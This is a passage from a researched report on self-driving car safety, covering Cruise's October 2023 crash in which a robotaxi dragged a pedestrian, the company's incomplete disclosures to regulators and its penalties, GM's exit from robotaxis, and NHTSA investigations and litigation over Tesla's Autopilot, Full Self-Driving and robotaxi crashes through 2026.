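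The cut applied to San Francisco and did not change Cruise's larger plans. The company already had permits for driverless rides in Phoenix, was building up a service in Austin, and had looked at Nashville, Japan and Dubai. It still wanted to grow in San Francisco. In June 2023, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had repeated a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion of revenue a year by 2030, Insurance Journal reported. Fortune (2024) describes Cruise as integral to GM's plan to sell only electric cars by 2035.

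### The crash of 2 October

At 9:29 p.m. a driverless Cruise car, a modified Chevrolet Bolt with no passengers, was waiting at a red light at Market and 5th Streets. A human-driven Nissan was waiting in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards the crosswalk on the far side. A woman walked into that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane, and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

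The table combines Exponent's timings with two early speeds that Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher who had criticized TuSimple, read from Exponent's graphs. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman merged the timelines from the published reports into one.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | about 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk |
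| 5.3 before | about 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| 4.7 before | about 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| 2.9 before | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| 1.17 before | 17.9 | She falls from the Nissan |
| 0.78 before | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 before | 19.1 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Its front bumper hits her |
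| 0.23 after | Slowing | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 after | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 after | Rising, to a peak of 7.7 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 after | 0 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. Police cited both that driver and the woman for traffic violations, and judged the driver most at fault.

Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled hearing the bumps. Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them, and firefighters freed the seriously injured woman from under the car.

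### Whether the car could have avoided her

Cruise later wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent said more cautiously in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But the stopping distances in the same analysis suggest that the collision could have been avoided. Exponent calculated that the car would have stopped short of her if the software had sent a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, about half a second earlier than it did.

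She landed in the lane at that same moment, 0.78 seconds before impact. A system that waited until she was in its lane would have had no time to recognize her and still stop, so it could only have hit her at a lower speed. If it had started to react when the Nissan hit her, it would have had 2.1 seconds to decide what to do and could still have stopped in time.

The Cruise car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, and 4.8 seconds before impact its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either path would cross the Cruise car's own, not whether the two might collide with each other, so it had no plan for the aftermath of such a collision. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the Cruise car began to lose track of her. When it finally braked, it was responding to an unidentified object in the road.

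A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent estimates that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and a little over a second more to stop from this speed, which is longer than the 2.9 seconds available. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. It accepts the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian because the software predicted with confidence that she would be gone in time, which few people would excuse in a human driver, and then uses human reaction times to explain why the car hit her. He also points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whereas this car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane.

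Koopman's objection is good, because developers promote driverless cars partly on their wide view and fast reactions. The Nissan's driver caused the first injury and bears most of the blame for the second impact, but the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian if Cruise had designed its software to treat a collision in the next lane as a hazard.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision in one of two main ways, depending on what the car had hit, how hard, and on which side. After a serious collision, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a milder one, it would perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, pulling over to the outermost lane to avoid stopping in traffic.

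The car's software located an impact by looking up where its sensors had last placed the object. By then the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and wrongly recorded a side impact, which called for the milder response.

A second error made the result worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the milder response should have let it stay where it was. But the digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software searched for a better place to stop. The car moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping, too soon for any human to advise it.

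According to Exponent, losing track of what she was did not contribute to this decision. After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as if it were a person. It therefore allowed for having hit someone, but it got that person's location wrong. Exponent also found no broken sensor, computer or brake. The system worked as Cruise had built it, which puts the dragging under what engineers call the safety of the intended function. The software was pursuing a sensible goal based on incorrect information about the scene, so "misaligned" would be a poor description.

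Her body held back one of the car's wheels, which began to spin at a different speed from the others. According to programmer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software classified this as a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car, which might otherwise have gone on for as much as 100 feet. The stop was not a response to detecting her, even though her legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout.

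Pulling over after a collision makes sense when the car has scraped a van, because a stationary car can cause another crash, but it is dangerous when a person may be underneath. In its filing for the third recall, Cruise said the manoeuvre was meant to reduce "safety risks and other disruption". Koopman suggests that public anger over stranded robotaxis may have encouraged the company to get its cars moving quickly, though the published documents don't settle whether it did. If he is right, complaints about blocked streets contributed to the behaviour that injured the pedestrian. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision and locate everyone nearby before it moves. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

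### What two years of driving could have revealed

Cruise's cars had been running the faulty collision software since October 2021. After the crash, Cruise used its driving records and simulations to estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise had driven just over five million miles in total. The chance of the fault occurring at least once in that distance was about 40 per cent at the higher of those rates and about 5 per cent at the lower. Cruise could therefore easily have driven for two years without encountering it.

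But Cruise could have found the fault before a person ended up under a car. Its software classified the location of every collision it detected, including harmless ones, and engineers could have compared those classifications with the video. They could have checked the lane labels on the map without any collision. The search that Cruise carried out after the crash took about three weeks and used methods it already had. Koopman quotes Cruise staff calling the scenario an "insane hypothetical". That is fair for the exact chain of events with the Nissan, but the fault depended only on a pedestrian being on the ground in front of the car, which is a much more ordinary result of a collision.

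Cruise may also have had more collisions to learn from than it acknowledged. It described the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in its five million miles. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, it had counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injury. The agency's summary gives no dates for most of these, and some may have happened later or with a safety operator aboard, so the count does not necessarily contradict Cruise's claim.

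Outsiders could not easily notice a pattern. NHTSA opened that investigation on 16 October 2023 based on four incidents, and 404 Media reported that the agency knew of two of them only from videos on Reddit. In one, a Cruise car accelerated into a crosswalk while two women and two children were crossing. Nobody had to report the incident, because the car did not hit them.

Koopman argues that the earlier trouble with emergency crews showed Cruise had taken safety operators out of its cars too soon. An operator could not have fixed the collision software, but would almost certainly have kept the car from moving again after it stopped.

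### The recall of November 2023

On 3 October, the day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, said no. Vogt called the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointed to Cruise's overall safety record. The cars kept driving with the same software until 24 October, when the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because the company had not told the agency about the dragging. Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in other states two days later.

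Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) on the crash, dated 2 November, covers 950 driving systems. The recall updated the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary after the 2 October collision. The company first installed the update in test cars with safety operators, and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to the road.

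In the filing, Cruise did not mention any change to how its cars anticipate a collision between other road users or how soon they brake for one. An updated car in the same place could still have hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, but should then have stayed still. Cruise gave up its robotaxi business before the driverless fleet returned to service, so the repair was never used in the driverless operation it was written for.

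## Cruise: what it told regulators and what followed, October 2023 to 2025

Cruise took about a month to write a fix for its collision software and about as long to describe the dragging to NHTSA in writing. Most public knowledge of that month comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise published in January 2024. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, including internal chat messages that show who knew what at a given hour.

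### How staff learned of the dragging

A contractor whom Cruise sent to the scene on the night of 2 October found blood and skin on the road, two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. The contractor took more than 100 photos and videos and, by their own later account to investigators, had some understanding that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise asked the contractor to bring in the phone instead of posting the pictures in the usual chat channel, which the contractor took to be for the woman's privacy. The pictures reached Cruise's incident database at 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. on, but it does not record who looked at which picture.

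Cruise's managers were working from a 14-second video that the Cruise car had sent at 9:32 p.m. It showed the Nissan throwing the woman into the Cruise car's path, but ended before the Cruise car moved again and dragged her. A 45-second recording from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m. Nobody knew about it for another four hours, because the system alerted staff only after all the car's other data had uploaded.

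Matthew Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out what had happened from data at the remote assistance centre. At 3:45 a.m. he wrote in the emergency chat channel, which had 77 employees in it, that the car had driven another one or two car lengths after stopping. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was underneath at the time, and Wood said he believed so. Staff discussed this on a 6 a.m. crisis call with more than 100 people. During the call, West, the chief operating officer, told Vogt and five other senior leaders. According to Luu, Vogt replied by suggesting they simulate what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful".

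### What Cruise told the press

Vogt was thinking about the news coverage. The fire department's first statement described a woman pinned under an autonomous vehicle but did not mention the Nissan, so early stories blamed Cruise. The company had video that disproved those stories, and it was trying to expand in San Francisco. Its emergency response soon focused mainly on correcting the story, and one vice-president wrote that Cruise was "under siege".

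Just after midnight, communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know this was false. Senior leaders knew by their 6:45 a.m. meeting and discussed amending the company's public statement, but decided against it because, one participant recalled, "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Staff kept giving reporters the false line into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published it. Staff also showed journalists a 21-second clip that ended at the impact.

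*Forbes* asked Cruise about the dragging on 5 October, after hearing of it from Aaron Peskin, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors. Cruise chose not to respond, and the magazine's article the next day was apparently the first public report of the dragging. The company dropped the "complete stop" line on 13 October, when one of its lawyers first saw it and objected.

Cruise repeated to the press a statement that senior staff knew to be false, the clearest case of concealment in what it told outsiders that day. Its head of communications argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". That may justify keeping a distressing video private, but it does not justify repeating a false statement.

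### "The video speaks for itself"

Cruise's routine for briefing regulators after a crash was to summarize the event, play the video and wait for questions. On 3 October staff planned to do the same with the 45-second recording, which they said would need no explanation.

Some managers had wanted to show less of the video. Soon after 1 a.m., before they knew the car had dragged the woman, the head of government affairs proposed a clip for policymakers that ended when she landed in front of the car. Two colleagues argued for the longest video then available, and Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that regulators ever saw a shorter version instead of the full video. But the plan now depended on Wood, who was playing the video from his home computer over a bad connection.

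| Time, 3 October | Audience | The video | The dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Mayor's transport adviser | Played twice, with connection problems | Not mentioned; the adviser noticed the car move again but did not ask about it |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Kept freezing or going blank | Not mentioned; Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed | Not mentioned; Cruise sent the full video on 13 October |
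| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by phone | None; the two sides disagree on whether Cruise offered it | Not mentioned; Cruise sent the full video on 19 October |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | Played several times without trouble | Confirmed when officials asked |

Before the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and Wood prepared an answer in case anyone raised it. Nobody at NHTSA had seen the movement, so nobody asked about it. At least two participants told investigators that Wood had paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Someone in the meeting then said that a car should never drive off while a person is trapped under it. Accounts differ on whether Wood or a regulator said this first, and the remark was probably about the rescue, but no one from Cruise pointed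 out that the car had done this.

The DMV's director was at Cruise's offices that morning for a previously arranged meeting about expanding the San Francisco fleet. Cruise's head of government affairs had already emailed the director a summary of the crash that left out the dragging. DMV officials remember being shown a video that ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remember the full recording playing, with glitches, but one of them agreed with the DMV. A forensic search of Wood's computer could not determine which version was played. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video and that the officials had probably been unable to see the end. It added that the dispute didn't matter, because Cruise never told the officials about the dragging.

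The commission's analyst, who spoke to Cruise by phone, gave a more damaging account in a sworn declaration. According to the summary in CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023), a Cruise manager told the analyst that the car had stopped immediately on impact but did not say what the car did next.

At the last meeting, the internet connection held and the full video played. City officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present were seeing the full video for the first time, and one described the moment when the car moved again as a "jolt of lightning". Showing the video could inform regulators of a serious injury, but whether it did depended on one engineer's home internet and on an official thinking to ask.

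By then Cruise also had good reason to think that its earlier briefings had failed. Soon after the DMV meeting, according to Luu, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in" to the car's second movement. Engineers showed senior leaders a chart of that movement at 12:40 p.m., but nobody called the DMV back.

### What the written reports left out

At the time, NHTSA's crash-reporting order required a report within one day and an update after ten, each with a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal drafted Cruise's first report and, by their own account to investigators, did not know about the dragging. Colleagues made small edits, such as changing "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her. The deputy general counsel had called the car's movement the biggest issue that same morning, but approved the draft even though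 it did not mention the movement. The report Cruise filed at 2:37 p.m. omitted the dragging, which was visible in the video the company had sent NHTSA about an hour earlier.

The ten-day report, which NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates to 11 October, repeated the first account and said there were no updates. The paralegal had asked colleagues for updates and had misread a reply about the woman's medical condition as covering the whole incident. No lawyer checked the report. Cruise did not correct the account until 3 November, after GM had urged it to. One of Cruise's lawyers still thought the correction unnecessary because the recall filing would cover the same facts.

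Some employees believed that the order required them to report only the collision itself. Quinn Emanuel noted that this is hard to reconcile with the order's words "post-crash details". The employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system also disagreed with them, but was on holiday when the crash happened.

Cruise's written answers to the CPUC were only slightly better. It submitted them on 19 October, the last day allowed, with the full video attached. The text described the car's attempt to pull out of its lane but didn't mention that a woman was under it.

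### The suspension

On 10 October the DMV asked for a longer recording from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed the department a nine-minute video from six cameras, without the low front views that best showed the impact and the dragging. An official reportedly objected that this was not the video the department had seen before, and asked for the nine-camera version. Cruise uploaded the 45-second recording that day. The official's objection gives only limited support to Cruise's claim about the first briefing, because the 14-second clip also had nine views.

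By the next meeting, on 16 October, the officials were angry. They said Cruise had misled them, and a Highway Patrol official later told a Cruise vice-president that they felt "punked". The DMV had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

Cruise was still seeking a larger fleet, although a DMV official had told it that the department wanted to finish with the crash before discussing one. On 23 October the same vice-president asked a political consultant why the DMV had gone quiet about the request, and the consultant reported that the DMV was considering revoking Cruise's permit. Vogt telephoned the director the next morning, in what he called a "Hail Mary", but the DMV issued its suspension order at 10:28 a.m. The news came as GM was announcing a driverless service in Japan with Honda, according to Auto Dealer Today's *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits* (2023).

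California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* gives two main grounds, that the department had determined the cars were not safe for public operation and that, according to the department, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety operators. In a blog post 21 minutes after the order, Vogt wrote that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video". The CPUC later called this misleading because the commission had waited 15 days for a full account.

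### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards government. Its best argument is that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV on 3 October would have been unlikely to send the video to NHTSA the same afternoon and discuss it with city officials, because the agencies were likely to share information.

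This is persuasive about the plan Cruise's staff made that morning, but much weaker about their silence once the plan had failed. Several employees told investigators that colleagues who had been in the DMV meeting were relieved, and one recalled a remark that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". The law firm answered that relief afterwards does not prove an intent to deceive "in the first instance". That is true, but Cruise then had ten days to send the DMV the recording and did not.

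The firm was also working for Cruise and GM. Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, had proposed an outside review on the day of the suspension because, as he wrote to a colleague, "the word of Cruise employees won't be trusted". Bleich had attended the DMV briefing. The firm interviewed no regulators, and some of the contractors and laid-off staff it approached declined to talk or did not answer. Most of the evidence against Cruise comes from the report, so it is not a whitewash. But its chronology is more reliable than its conclusions about intent, because the chronology rests on time-stamped messages.

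The CPUC's rules forbid companies from misleading the commission by leaving out essential facts, even unintentionally.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had given NHTSA a false record with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The false record was the written report of 3 October. Cruise's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report had applied the finding about intent to the oral briefings, so that finding does not formally contradict the admission. The two are still hard to reconcile, because Quinn Emanuel had attributed the omission in the written report to weak supervision and a misreading of the rules.

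A company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial, and in their announcement the prosecutors named no employee who had the intent. But Cruise has admitted in writing to a knowing omission, which counts as concealment. Nobody has proved that it knowingly omitted anything from the briefings.

### Penalties, departures and a supervised return

Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide on 26 October, saying it wanted to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). The next day it told NHTSA that no new incident had prompted the pause and that cars with safety operators would keep running. It later stopped those too, along with its manually driven cars.

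Vogt left, as did the chief product officer and the head of communications. Nine more people left in December, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. On 14 December, Cruise announced that it was cutting 24 per cent of its staff.

The fines came the following year:

- **June 2024, CPUC: $112,500.** Cruise had offered $75,000. A judge asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had kept the commission waiting, and Cruise raised its offer to that sum. Claims Journal (2024) describes this as the maximum penalty, though in its December order the commission had also cited a law that allows up to $100,000 per offence.
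- **September 2024, NHTSA: $1.5 million.** Cruise also agreed to at least two years of regular reports on its mileage, software changes and traffic violations. A review of its older crash reports turned up four more that lacked necessary details, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.
- **November 2024, federal prosecutors: $500,000.** Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they can still take the case to court if Cruise breaks the terms within three years.

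These add up to about $2.1 million. SFist's *Cruise fined $112,500 by CPUC over pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million in a separate settlement and that state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation. The fullest account of the company's conduct is therefore still the one its own lawyers wrote.

In 2024, Cruise resumed testing in Arizona with safety operators at the wheel. It also announced plans to have people drive its cars in Mountain View and Sunnyvale, California (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*).

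### Why GM gave up

On 10 December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to expand the business and an "increasingly competitive" market. It planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own to work on Super Cruise, its hands-off driver assistance, with the eventual aim of building fully autonomous private cars. GM was returning to a product that requires drivers to keep their eyes on the road and catch the software's mistakes.

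The fines had little to do with GM's decision to leave robotaxis. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*, and all three penalties together equal about 18 hours of spending at that rate. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, against revenue of less than $500 million.

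But GM had tolerated those losses while Cruise was adding cars and cities, and Barra's forecasts were still optimistic four months before the crash. After October 2023 GM paid for another year of development, during which Cruise gave no driverless rides and Waymo expanded. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* describes the market GM was leaving as costly and "full of reputational pitfalls".

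Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid about the crash, because the DMV listed the danger of the cars as a separate reason for suspending them. But with candour, Cruise would have had mainly an engineering problem to solve, and it had a software fix for the dragging within a month. Instead it also had to replace its leadership and regain the agencies' trust. That probably lengthened the halt, though GM itself cited only money and competition, and a robotaxi business losing more than $1 billion a year might not have survived even a shorter halt.

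## Tesla: after the recall, 2024 to 2026

Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin, Texas, six months after GM gave up robotaxis for driver assistance. By then, NHTSA had spent more than a year examining whether Tesla's recall of two million cars had made Autopilot safer.

### The recall query

NHTSA opened its recall query on 25 April 2024, four and a half months after Tesla filed the recall. It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software, none with a recorded injury, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), groups them into the same three kinds of crash that had led to the recall: nine frontal collisions, six crashes in which the car lost grip, and five that followed a driver accidentally switching off Autosteer.

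All three kinds of crash therefore recurred after the fix, but the 20 crashes alone are not enough to tell whether they had become rarer, because that also depends on how far people drove with the new software. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage with and without the update, which would allow a comparison.

The letter also raised doubts about the update. To reduce confusion over whether Autosteer was on, Tesla had added a setting that let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two. With this setting on, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also switch off cruise control, and the car would slow down enough for the driver to notice. But in cars already on the road, the setting was off by default. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving.

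Tesla had also made the attention checks stricter in the moments just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and it changed their sensitivity after the recall. When NHTSA's test centre covered the cabin camera, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began, so a driver who blocked the camera apparently got much the same supervision as before.

Tesla had also released two updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one for turn lanes on fast roads. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall, and it asked why the company had left the fixes out, as it had questioned the emergency-light update in 2021.

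Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher, said Tesla had tried to get away with "the least possible remedy" (Krisher (2024), in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*). He was guessing at Tesla's motive, but a safety feature that is off by default is hard to defend. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said no monitoring technology can force people to pay attention once a machine steers, an objection that would apply even to a better update. If she is right, restricting where Autopilot works would do more good than improving its warnings. Safety experts told Krisher that NHTSA could require such a restriction, or even make Tesla disable the system until it was fixed.

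NHTSA does not appear to have done either. The query seems to have remained open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began, with no published conclusion. According to Tesla's quarterly filing with NHTSA, 98.8 per cent of the recalled cars had the update by the end of 2025, so the agency has been assessing a remedy already installed in nearly all of them.

### The Benavides verdict

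A Florida jury reached a decision about Autopilot before NHTSA did. On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

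On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The two sides had also argued over the car's detailed record of the crash. Tesla said it could not find the record, but an expert for the victims' side later recovered it from the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla denied hiding anything. A family that could not afford a forensic expert would have had to accept Tesla's answer.

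Tesla blames the crash on McGee's negligence and denies that the car had a design defect (CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*). McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The jury put most of the responsibility on McGee and a third on Tesla. But looking away because the car is steering is the kind of misuse that NHTSA had called foreseeable in 2017.

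At the end of August 2025, Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict. Insurance Journal reported that Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there.

Two groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The Chamber of Commerce objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not industry standard. That objection is weaker because the NTSB had recommended such features to Tesla in 2017. The electric-car news site Electrek thinks the punitive award matters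 because the jury had seen internal evidence and compared Tesla's marketing with what Autopilot could do. It warns that capping punitive damages at three times compensation would make them a weaker deterrent. Based on the compensation awarded against Tesla, that cap would cut the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million.

### Three investigations of "Full Self-Driving"

"Full Self-Driving" (FSD), which Tesla now labels "(Supervised)", was in far more cars by this time. NHTSA opened two investigations into how FSD drives and one into how Tesla reports crashes involving any of its systems.

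| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor visibility | 17 October 2024 | 2,410,002, later 3,203,754 | Engineering analysis from 18 March 2026; further questions on 2 July 2026 |
| Late crash reports | 19 August 2025 | About 2,600,000 | Questions to Tesla, most recently on 10 October 2025 |
| Traffic violations | 7 October 2025 | 2,882,566 | Questions to Tesla on 3 December 2025 |

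The visibility investigation stems from Tesla's decision to remove radar from its driver assistance and rely on cameras alone, a change it began in mid-2021. Sun glare, fog and dust can blind a camera, so Tesla added software meant to detect when the cameras' view was impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

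The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months later, and began developing an improved warning system the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company told investors that it had solved the glare problem with a technique it called "direct photon-counting". Nearly a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

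An engineering analysis is typically the stage before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. When this one began, NHTSA added six more recent incidents to review. In July the agency asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026)). The document is not public, but its title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, which the company was giving up.

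Nine crashes is a small number for a system in three million cars, but NHTSA thinks crashes may have been under-reported because of limitations in Tesla's data and labelling. Tesla told the agency that these limitations had prevented it from identifying every crash with FSD engaged.

NHTSA's audit of late reports, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), concerns the same weakness. It lists more than 120 reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crash. Tesla had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. One of the late reports covers one of the visibility crashes. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

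That explanation may be true, and NHTSA has not accused Tesla of waiting deliberately. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash, which would help distinguish a technical fault from a decision to delay. It also asked about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla in complaints or warranty claims but that might never have reached the regulator.

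The traffic-violation investigation began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Owners reported 44 of the 58. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), six crashes happened after a Tesla entered a junction against a red light. In at least some of them, the car had first come to a complete stop, which would have given the driver good reason to think it had detected the light. Other cars turned into oncoming lanes or tried to enter roads the wrong way. The agency is examining whether such moves happen too suddenly for a driver to prevent them, in which case telling the driver to supervise offers little protection.

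Several red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. A fix at one junction does not show whether the cars would make the same mistake elsewhere. Tesla also issued an FSD update in the week the investigation opened, according to Carrier Management (2025). By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints from the public (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

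The February 2023 recall had already covered cars that drove straight on from a turn-only lane. The 2025 investigation has 11 reports of similar lane errors, including cars that turned from a lane marked for going straight. Either Tesla's fix did not fully work or the behaviour returned in later software. Without the cars' recordings, outsiders can't tell which, or whether the red-light cases were perception failures or misaligned behaviour.

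### From a dozen cars to the Cybercab

Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Within days, NHTSA asked about apparent traffic violations. Tesla nevertheless began removing the observers on 22 January 2026.

The most detailed recent count of Tesla's robotaxi crashes is in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter that is openly critical of Tesla but uses NHTSA's data. It counts 43 crashes between July 2025 and September 2026, 19 with an observer aboard and 24 without. The driverless crashes first appear in May 2026, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles by then, or roughly one reported crash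 per 80,000 miles.

That rate does not by itself justify the newsletter's title, because it can include minor bumps that most human drivers never report to anyone and crashes that another driver caused. In one crash on the list, a Model Y carrying two passengers hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, and a passenger later reported seeking medical care (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*).

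In five of the crashes, a remote operator was driving the car. According to the public reports, in four of them the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took control. Remote driving goes beyond remote assistance, and Motorhead found no instance of it in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. A Level 4 car may stop when it cannot handle a situation, so the practice does not disprove Tesla's claim to that level. But it adds a new source of danger when the software has already failed. Tesla recorded its driving system as engaged in all five crashes.

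On 3 September 2026, just after the month with the most driverless crashes, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Cybercabs had been in eight crashes by mid-November. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the eight happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 mph, and that the two crashes with injuries happened at higher speeds, in tests with a driver aboard.

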